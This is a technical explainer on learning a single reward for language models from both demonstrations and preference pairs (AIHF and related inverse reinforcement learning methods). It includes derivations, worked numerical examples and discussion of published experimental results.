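# Learning one reward from demonstrations and preference pairs: joint inverse reinforcement learning for language models

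## Demonstrations, preference pairs and the usual order of training

Joint inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models, the further training that turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers requests well. These methods estimate one reward, a function that scores how good a response is, from both examples of good responses and judgements about which of two responses is better. In standard practice, developers first train the model to imitate the examples, then fit a reward to the judgements alone, and finally train the model to earn a high reward. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents a joint alternative called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It keeps almost all of the standard procedure but fits the reward to both the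 examples and the judgements.

### The two kinds of data

A demonstration is a prompt x with one response y that a person or a strong model wrote and that the developers treat as good. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026), a tutorial that shares most of its authors with the AIHF paper, gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a short, polite reply that apologises, mentions unexpected difficulties and promises a new date.

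A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a rater preferred. The usual symbols are y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser. In the same example, the loser is the advice to tell the professor you were busy and leave him to deal with it.

A demonstration picks out one response from everything the writer could have written, while a preference pair only ranks two responses, both of which may be bad. But judging responses is easier than writing them, and Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations typically cost more to collect.

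### The sequential pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, is the classic account of the staged procedure. The team hired about 40 contractors and built a separate dataset for each of three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x; in this role the model goes by the name "policy". SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated responses:

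$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so log π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. SFT is therefore ordinary next-token prediction on good answers. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

The second stage fits a reward model r(x, y) to preference pairs. It needs some link between scores and choices, and nearly everyone uses the formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

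$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference in reward matters. A difference of zero means a coin flip, a difference of 1 means that raters pick the better response about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. The developers then choose the reward under which the recorded choices are most probable:

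$$\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A single ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs. The judgements are noisy, though. Ouyang and colleagues found that two trained contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that in cross-validation, the reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group about 70% of the time.

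In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels) and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes the better-scoring responses more probable, in small steps. A penalty keeps the policy near a fixed reference model π0, which in this pipeline is the SFT model:

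$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence, D_KL, is the average of log(π/π0) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. The temperature β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy would produce strange responses that the reward model overrates, since the reward model was trained only on responses like the SFT model's.

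The pipeline works, so any alternative has to be compared with it. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The stages do influence one another a little. Ouyang and colleagues started the reward model from the weights of an SFT model, and before reinforcement learning they shifted all rewards by a constant so that the demonstrations scored zero on average. They also used the reward model's scores to decide which SFT model to keep. But they did not use demonstrations in the loss that fitted the reward model.

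Developers of reasoning models have since added another source of reward, a program that checks whether an answer is right. Zeng and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-R1 was trained with such a program on mathematics and coding problems, so those problems need no learned reward. DeepSeek-R1's developers still used demonstrations and preferences in the final stages, because a version they trained with this reward alone mixed languages in its responses.

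### Solving the KL-regularised objective

The third-stage objective has an exact solution, and everything in the joint approach rests on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short derivation. Fix a prompt x and fold the penalty into the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

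The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

With this substitution the objective becomes

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

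The second term does not depend on π. The first is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the optimal policy for the reward r. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

If π0 makes two responses equally likely and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the better one a probability of 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and nearly 100% at β = 0.1. As β grows very large, the policy approaches π0.

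The rescaling factor Z(x), called the partition function, is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^510 possible responses of a hundred tokens. Nobody can compute that sum, so developers approximate π_r with reinforcement learning instead of calculating it directly.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the optimal policy nor the Bradley-Terry probabilities. A reward is therefore determined only up to such an offset, which is why the InstructGPT team could shift theirs freely.

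Li and colleagues use the closed form to criticize the sequential pipeline. In that pipeline π0 is the SFT model, so the final policy is a product of two separate estimates, one from demonstrations and one from preferences. Suppose two responses are equally good and SFT has rightly given them equal probability. If label noise leads the reward model to favour one of them, nothing in the reward model's training corrects the error, and the final policy inherits it. A spurious reward gap of 0.3 corresponds to raters choosing one response only 57% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it turns an even split in the policy into about 95 to 5. With plenty of labels for similar prompts the noise should average out, so the criticism is strongest where preference data are scarce.

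### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from the behaviour of someone who is presumably pursuing it.

Stated this way, the problem has too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any expert. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and others developed from 2008, avoids this by assuming that the probability of a behaviour rises exponentially with its reward. The expert may make mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. A constant reward then fits a skilled expert badly, because it makes clumsy behaviour as likely as skilled behaviour. The optimal policy π_r has the same exponential form. If π0 is uniform, the KL penalty reduces to a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading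 probability widely, which gives maximum-entropy IRL its name.

SFT uses the same demonstrations and normally yields no explicit reward, for the plain reason that its formula contains a π and no r. The training adjusts the probabilities of tokens directly. In robotics this is behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. One can, after the fact, rearrange the closed form into

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

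and read a reward off any policy. But that takes a choice of π0 and β, neither of which SFT ever used, and a different choice gives a different reward.

Li (2024) argues in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* that the SFT stage benefits from learning an explicit reward. Zeng and colleagues agree in their tutorial, mainly because of distribution shift. A cloned policy that makes one odd move lands in a situation the demonstrations never covered, where it errs again, and in the worst case the losses grow with the square of the length of the task. A policy with a reward to pursue has some basis for recovering. However, the tutorial also cites a newer result in which exact minimisation of the SFT loss gives guarantees that do not worsen on long tasks. Exact minimisation is out of reach for a neural network, so the question remains open, but the older quadratic bound is not enough on its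 own to justify learning a reward.

Zeng and colleagues ask two questions about standard practice. Why do existing algorithms learn rewards only from preferences, when demonstrations can also support an estimate of the reward? And why must training be split into separate stages, if both estimates maximise a likelihood?

Part of the answer to the first question is surely computational. The offset Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so fitting a pair takes two evaluations of the reward. The probability of a demonstration under π_r still depends on Z(x), which is a sum of 10^510 terms.

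Li and colleagues grant that training in stages can make computation easier, but it uses the data less fully. Staging also had a practical reason. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between responses that SFT models had written, so the preference dataset could hardly have existed before the first stage was over. This reason doesn't apply to a developer who downloads both datasets ready-made.

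### Work before AIHF

The idea of combining the two kinds of data predates its use on language models. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games without access to the score. They first trained the agent to imitate an expert player, then fitted a reward model to comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long, and kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. In most runs, a program that consulted the true game score, rather than a person, compared the clips. The combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

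The pipeline described so far is staged, but the team also tried a variant that used demonstrations to train the reward model. They paired clips of the expert with clips from the agent's early play and automatically labelled the expert's clip as the better one. This helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore a lot before it scores. It hurt in Breakout because the expert had not used the best strategy (tunnelling behind the wall), so the reward model learned from the labels to rate mediocre play as good. Any method that treats demonstrations as evidence about the reward runs this risk.

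Roboticists at Stanford came closer to a joint estimate. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the lane, and kept a probability distribution over the weights. Demonstrations gave the starting distribution, and answers to preference questions then narrowed it. Each source had its own noise parameter. Fifteen people used the method to train a real robot arm and rated it above IRL alone. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, extended the work and proved that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting preferences first.

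That theorem shows that a robot that has already seen demonstrations can choose more informative questions. It doesn't show that training should follow the same order, because once the data are collected, the method multiplies the two likelihoods, and their order doesn't affect the result. Both papers also omit the normalising sum over all possible trajectories from their formula for the starting distribution, even though that sum depends on the weights. This omission matters for later work, where the counterpart of the sum is Z(x).

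AIHF replaced the hand-picked features and the distribution over weights with a single neural reward fitted to both datasets. The paper's title changed in a November 2024 revision and again for ICLR 2025, and its main claim also changed. In June 2024, Li and colleagues reported the largest gains where good preference data are scarce. *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports them where the amounts of the two kinds of data are unbalanced, whichever kind is scarcer.

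## How likely a demonstration is under a given reward

To treat a demonstration as evidence about a reward, one has to know how probable that response would be if the reward were the true one. Under maximum-entropy IRL, demonstrators behave like the optimal policy π_r, so the demonstration log-likelihood is the logarithm of its closed form:

$$\log \pi_r(y\mid x)=\log \pi_0(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

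The first term is fixed because it depends only on the reference model. The second rises with the reward of the demonstrated response. The third penalizes giving high rewards to every response, since Z(x) grows whenever any response's reward grows.

Choosing the parameters φ of the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible is maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. Papers usually write it as a bilevel problem, which means one optimisation inside another:

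$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_{r_\phi}(y\mid x)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_{r_\phi}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]$$

The likelihood depends on the reward r and the temperature β only through their ratio, r/β. Doubling both changes no probability, so we cannot determine β from demonstrations alone. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) set it to 1 in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*.

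### The gradient

Nobody can compute Z(x), but its gradient turns out to be an average, and one can estimate an average by sampling:

$$\nabla_\phi \log Z(x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,\frac{\nabla_\phi r(x,y')}{\beta}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y')\big]$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

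A step along it raises the reward of what the demonstrator wrote and lowers the reward of what the policy would have written.

Take a prompt with three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), β is 1, and the current reward is (1, 0, 0). Multiplying each probability by exp(r) gives (1.359, 0.3, 0.2). These add up to Z = 1.859, so the optimal policy is about (0.731, 0.161, 0.108). Now a demonstrator gives the second response. If the three rewards are free parameters, the gradient is

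$$(0,\,1,\,0)-(0.731,\,0.161,\,0.108)=(-0.731,\ 0.839,\ -0.108)$$

Most of the downward correction falls on the first response, which the policy had wrongly favoured. A step of size 1 moves the reward to (0.269, 0.839, −0.108) and the policy to roughly (0.428, 0.454, 0.118). The third response becomes slightly more probable even though its reward fell, because Z fell proportionally more than the response's exponentiated reward.

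The catch is that the samples have to come from the optimal policy for the current reward, and that policy changes with every step. Li gets around the nesting with a fact from the closed-form solution: the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective is β log Z(x). One can therefore replace log Z by a maximisation over policies, and the bilevel problem becomes

$$\max_{\phi}\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}},\,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')}{\beta}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]$$

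This leaves out log π0(y|x), which is constant. Reward updates widen the gap between demonstrated and generated responses, and policy updates narrow it. Li proves that alternating the two reaches a point where the gradient is zero, but acknowledges that the theorem doesn't identify the policy at that point. Practical versions sample from a partly trained policy and pass the reward difference through a logistic function.

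There is also the question of how far a finite dataset can stand in for the demonstrators. Zeng and colleagues bound the error of the estimated log-likelihood. If rewards lie between 0 and C_r, and the reference model's log-probabilities never fall below C_p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error with N demonstrations is at most

$$(C_r-C_p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.014. C_p is a very large negative number for long responses, but that part of the error comes from log π0, which is the same for every reward and so cannot change how rewards rank. A more serious limitation is that the formula has no term for how flexible the reward model is, so it applies only to a reward fixed in advance. A reward chosen because it fits these 10,000 examples can still overfit them.

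### Token by token

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, the late-2024 revision of the AIHF paper, derive the likelihood for single tokens in an appendix. Write s_t for the prompt plus the first t tokens and a_t for the token that comes next. The derivation uses two functions:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1}),\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

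The soft value V(s) is the highest expected total of reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve from the text s onwards. Q(s, a) is the same quantity with the next token fixed as a. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but the natural choice for text is γ = 1.

The optimal policy picks tokens with probability π0(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), so for each token

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

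Now add this up over the response with γ = 1. The value V(s_1) appears with a plus sign in the first token's equation and with a minus sign in the second token's, and the two cancel. The same happens at every later position. The value of a finished response is zero, so only the starting value survives:

$$\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V(s_0)\Big)$$

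V(s_0) equals β log Z(x), so this is the whole-response formula again.

Suppose an email can begin with "Dear" or "Hey", each with probability one half under π0. After "Dear" the model writes "Professor" or "Prof", again with equal probability, while "Hey" is a complete greeting. "Dear Professor" gets a reward of 1 when complete, everything else gets 0, and β is 1. The soft value after "Dear" is log(0.5e + 0.5) ≈ 0.620, and the value at the start is about 0.357. "Dear" gets no reward by itself, but its log-probability rises by 0.620 − 0.357 = 0.263 because "Professor" can follow it. The log-probability of "Professor" after "Dear" then rises by 1 − 0.620 = 0.380. In total, the phrase's log-probability rises by 1 − 0.357 = 0.643, which raises its probability from 25% to about 48%.

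The cancellation is exact for every response because in text the next state is the old text plus one token. For a robot, whose next state is partly random, it holds only on average. Li and colleagues set up the general case with γ below 1. The terms still telescope, but the objective gives late tokens less weight than the plain log-probability does.

Differentiating V(s_0) gives the average reward gradient along sampled responses, which leads to the same formula as before, including the factor 1/β. The appendix includes this factor, but the corresponding lemma in the main text omits it. The omission hardly matters when training on demonstrations alone, because the learning rate absorbs a constant. But when the demonstration loss is combined with another loss, omitting the factor at β = 0.1 cuts the weight of the demonstrations tenfold.

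### With a free reward, the answer is SFT

If many people demonstrate the three responses from the earlier example in proportions p, the average gradient of the log-likelihood is (p − π_r)/β. It is zero only when the policy matches p, and this is the maximum because the log-likelihood is concave in the three rewards. Fitting the reward therefore gives the same policy as SFT, which also reproduces the proportions in the data. Li and colleagues show this for any finite set of responses with a uniform reference model. A different reference model changes the fitted reward but not the fitted policy, as long as it gives every demonstrated response some probability. By the rearranged closed form, the fitted reward is β log(p/π0), up to a constant for each prompt.

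The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues accurately describes inverse RL as SFT with the extra constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. But if the reward can be any function, every policy that stays within the support of π0 is optimal for some reward, so the constraint excludes none of them.

This also somewhat weakens the argument from distribution shift. If the two methods have the same exact optimum, they make the same mistakes when the text departs from the demonstrations.

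The equivalence shows up again in a formula that Li presents as a point in favour of reward learning. Writing the gradient in terms of the policy gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{demo}},\,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

which looks like a contrast between demonstrated and generated responses. However, the second term averages to zero for any policy, since Σ π ∇log π = ∇Σ π and probabilities always add up to one. What remains is the SFT gradient. The generated responses do have an effect in Li's experiments, but only because the code puts the difference through a log-sigmoid and reuses samples from an older version of the policy.

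So any advantage over SFT has to come from how one parameterises the reward, from training on the model's own samples, or from how the optimisation runs. Li's small example of an advantage is a case of the first. There are three responses, a uniform reference model, and a single demonstration, of the third response. SFT puts all its probability there. Inverse RL gives it

$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

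and keeps something for the other two. The R in this formula is a cap: Li assumes that rewards lie between 0 and R. Without the cap the reward would grow for ever and the policy would end up where SFT does. With R = 1 and β = 1 the demonstrated response gets 58%, but at β = 0.1 it gets 99.99%, and the protection is gone. One could also get a less extreme policy by stopping SFT early.

Parameterisation could matter more on real data. Most datasets have only one demonstration per prompt, which an unrestricted fit would memorise, so the fits need to be compared on new prompts. A reward network gives a finished response a single score, while a policy has to get each token right as it generates the response. If good responses are easier to recognise than to write, the reward may generalise better from the same examples. This is a plausible empirical claim about networks, but it does not follow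 from the likelihood.

### Linear rewards and matching features

There is one classical case in which the restriction on the reward has a clean meaning. Let the reward be a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = θ·f(x, y). The gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{demo}}}[f(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_r}[f(x,y)]\Big)$$

and vanishes when the policy's average features equal the demonstrators'. Many policies have the right averages. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues cites a duality theorem about which of them the likelihood selects. For a uniform reference model, fitting θ is the Lagrangian dual of this problem:

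$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[f(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{demo}}}[f(x,y)]$$

where H is entropy. (The tutorial prints the constraint without its right-hand side.) To see why, attach a multiplier λ to the constraint. For fixed λ the best policy is proportional to exp(λ·f), and putting it back into the Lagrangian leaves E[log Z] − λ·E_demo[f], which is minus the log-likelihood with λ = θ/β. Minimising the dual and maximising the likelihood are therefore the same calculation. If π0 is not uniform, the policy that comes out is the one closest to π0 in KL divergence among those with the right averages.

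Suppose the only feature is whether an email apologises, and 90% of the demonstrated emails apologise, compared with 30% of the reference model's. The fitted policy then apologises 90% of the time and in other respects writes as the reference model would. The weight on the feature is β(log 9 − log(3/7)), or about 3.0β. SFT would also have copied the demonstrators' greetings, length and punctuation, so the restricted reward gives a different policy from SFT, and a better one if apologising is the part that matters. A neural reward model has no such list of features, and its likelihood is no longer concave, so the theorem does not apply to it.

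### Training on demonstrations alone

If reward learning from demonstrations is useful, it should help before any preference data are used. Li tested this with two algorithms, one that trains a separate reward model and one that trains only a policy and derives the reward from it.

For the first, the team trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on 10,000 preferred responses from a public dialogue dataset by Anthropic. The resulting model scored higher than one trained with SFT on the same responses. The scores came from Beaver-7B, a public reward model that the team had also used to select those responses. The comparison is fair to SFT, which used the same data, but it measures how well each method learns to produce responses that Beaver-7B scores highly. The team trained the reward once, over the whole dataset, before training the policy, so in practice the procedure was rather close to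 ordinary RLHF with machine-generated responses as the rejected ones.

A more informative check used the rejected responses in the same dataset, which none of the methods were trained on. On test prompts, SFT gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, while both of Li's algorithms ranked the preferred response higher.

Li tested the policy-only algorithm on 50,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a large synthetic dataset, and reported average scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks cover common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. Pythia-1.4B scored 37.27 both before and after SFT, and 37.69 with the best setting of the new algorithm. The best setting raised the score of Zephyr-7B, which had already been through SFT, from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, a self-play method that trains the policy directly to favour demonstrations over its own earlier outputs,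 reached 61.02 after two rounds. The other three settings of Li's algorithm scored between 59.85 and 60.71, so how often the model generated fresh responses made more difference than the choice between Li's algorithm and SPIN. Li compared the settings on the leaderboard tasks, which slightly inflates the best setting's score.

Zeng and colleagues got larger gains in 2025 with a separate reward model that they retrained between rounds. In their first experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia on 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts written by a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, which other researchers had trained with PPO on human preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, the smaller model won 24% of comparisons with the larger model after SFT and 33% after inverse RL. The reward model also became more accurate from round to round at predicting unseen human judgements. None of those judgements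 were used to train the smaller model, but the larger model had learned from human preferences, so some of these gains come from distillation.

The second experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone SFT on UltraChat, and used the same dialogues to train a reward. The clearest improvement is on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers are graded out of 10 by a language model. RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

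| Model | MT-Bench | RewardBench, average (%) | RewardBench, safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.37 | 55.91 | 62.15 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.16 | 43.80 | 61.66 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.29 | 38.89 | 52.04 |
| Inverse RL, round 1 | 6.33 | 68.45 | 50.16 |
| Inverse RL, round 2 | 6.60 | 69.78 | 48.92 |

Inverse RL raised the average on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 60.03 to 61.73 and then to 62.76. The MT-Bench scores also appear in the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, but they come from this same experiment, not a replication.

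The gain over the SFT model is more than a point on MT-Bench from the same demonstrations, but it took much more computation. The gain over SPIN is harder to interpret because SPIN's second round collapsed here. That looks like a problem with this run, since the second round was better than the first in Li's experiments on a closely related model. Comparing only the first rounds shrinks the margin to 6.33 against 6.16.

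The RewardBench averages should also be read with care. The SFT and SPIN models have no reward model, so the test scores them by their log-probabilities. For the SFT model, this is the raw log-probability of the response, which falls as responses get longer, so a trained reward model ought to beat it. More worryingly, accuracy on safety fell from 62% to 49%, slightly below chance, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 74% to 88%. UltraChat is a general dialogue dataset and presumably has few examples of when to refuse. Li and colleagues warn that demonstrations cannot show precisely where the boundary between permissible and impermissible behaviour lies.

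All of these experiments change the sampling and the optimisation along with the reward, so we cannot tell from them which change helps. The tutorial mentions inverse RL methods that work offline, without generating new responses, and that keep a model's outputs more varied while still performing well on the task. If that holds up, the benefit does not come only from fresh samples.

### When demonstrators are not close to optimal

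All of this assumes that people choose responses in proportion to π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Zeng and colleagues trace this assumption to economic models of choice in which a person maximises expected reward minus a cost, such as the effort of processing information. They also point out that the model requires the chooser to know every available option. Someone writing an email considers perhaps three of the 10^510 possible versions.

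The formula's use of the reference model is also odd, because it implies that human demonstrators start from that model's habits and depart from them only to gain reward. The fitted reward above increases with how much more often demonstrators write a response than the model does, so typing errors earn a positive reward if people make more of them than the model.

More generally, maximising the likelihood favours whatever demonstrators write often, whether or not it is good. It amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the policy, which becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to something demonstrators write. The policy therefore has to give probability to their bad habits as well as their good ones. The likelihood weights every demonstration equally, so it does not provide the robustness to low-quality demonstrations that Li claims for reward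 learning.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the exponential model altogether. For each demonstrator k they ask for a number ε_k, an upper limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. They then keep every reward that is consistent with all the limits:

$$\mathcal{R}=\bigcap_k\Big\{r:\ \max_{\pi}J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\varepsilon_k\Big\}$$

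Here J_r(π) is the average total reward that the policy π earns under r. The conditions are linear in the reward, so a standard linear program can handle them for small problems. Each new demonstrator can shrink the set of rewards that meet the conditions but never enlarge it. The set still contains useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere, so the method selects the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline known to be worse, such as the pretrained model.

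The paper has two theorems about how close the set comes to the rewards that make the truly optimal behaviour optimal. In the first, the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second doesn't require a good demonstrator, but for every badly wrong reward there must be a demonstrator whose limit is nearly tight under a correct reward, and whose behaviour gains less than the optimal behaviour does when the wrong reward replaces the correct one. That demonstrator's limit then rules out the wrong reward. Many demonstrators who are each competent at something different can meet this condition together.

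Maximum-entropy estimates have no such guarantee. Kim and colleagues construct datasets on which the first theorem's error bound is arbitrarily small, but the maximum-entropy reward stays wrong by a fixed amount. They prove the same for a Bradley-Terry estimate from rankings of demonstrators, so adding comparisons does not necessarily fix the problem.

Their language-model experiment shows how the failure arises. The task is to solve arithmetic problems through a chain of calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators knows one tool and makes a dummy call wherever another is needed. In the pooled data, one demonstrator in five calls any given tool correctly. If the four wrong calls are identical and the reference model is neutral, maximum likelihood assigns the wrong call a reward β log 4 higher than the right one.

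Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score responses, and measured how often it scored the optimal response above one with a single wrong tool call or no tool call. Giving every response the same score would get 50%. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%. The feasible-set method averaged 70%, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. In a grid world with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one, the feasible-set method's error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while the maximum-entropy method's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

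These demonstrators are deliberately extreme, with systematic mistakes that outnumber their successes. When vetted contractors or a strong model write the dataset, the typical response is decent and errors are scattered, so no single bad response is common enough to seem to have a high reward. The exponential model is a tolerable approximation in that case. It is least reliable when most demonstrators share a weakness, and more data from similar demonstrators will not help.

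The alternative requires someone to supply the limits ε_k, and a limit that is too strict excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching validation performance, so the limits also have to be tuned. In their language-model experiment, they used the learned reward only to score responses, whereas the maximum-likelihood methods have also been tested by training a policy on the learned reward.

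## How likely a preference is under the same reward

Li and colleagues learn one reward from both demonstrations and comparisons. The optimal policy π_r gives the probability of each response when all responses are available. They use it to derive how likely a rater is to prefer each response when shown only two.

This step needs an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. If people write response A three times as often as response B, then raters who see only A and B pick A three times as often. The probability of a recorded choice is therefore

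$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)+\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}$$

Z(x) divides every term, so it cancels, and what remains is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}+\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

This is the comparison likelihood. Its gradient needs no samples from the policy:

$$\nabla_\phi\log P=\frac{1-P}{\beta}\big(\nabla_\phi r(x,y_w)-\nabla_\phi r(x,y_l)\big)$$

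A step along the gradient of log P raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's. The factor 1 − P makes the step small for pairs whose observed preference is already likely under the reward.

The Bradley-Terry formula omits the π0 term, which vanishes for a given pair only if the reference model gives both responses the same probability. It vanishes for every pair only if π0 is uniform. Li and colleagues state this condition and then use Bradley-Terry, but their language-model experiments start from SFT models, which are far from uniform.

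### Choosing like a writer or judging by reward

In the earlier three-response example, π0 is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), β is 1 and the reward is (1, 0, 0), so the optimal policy is about (0.731, 0.161, 0.108). With π0 included, the probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second is 0.731/(0.731 + 0.161), or about 0.82. Without π0, it is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. The second and third responses have equal rewards, but the formula with π0 gives the second a 60% chance of being preferred because the reference model generates it more often.

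The formula with π0 describes raters who choose between responses as they would when writing, so their habits affect the choice, whereas the formula without π0 describes raters who consider only how good each response is.

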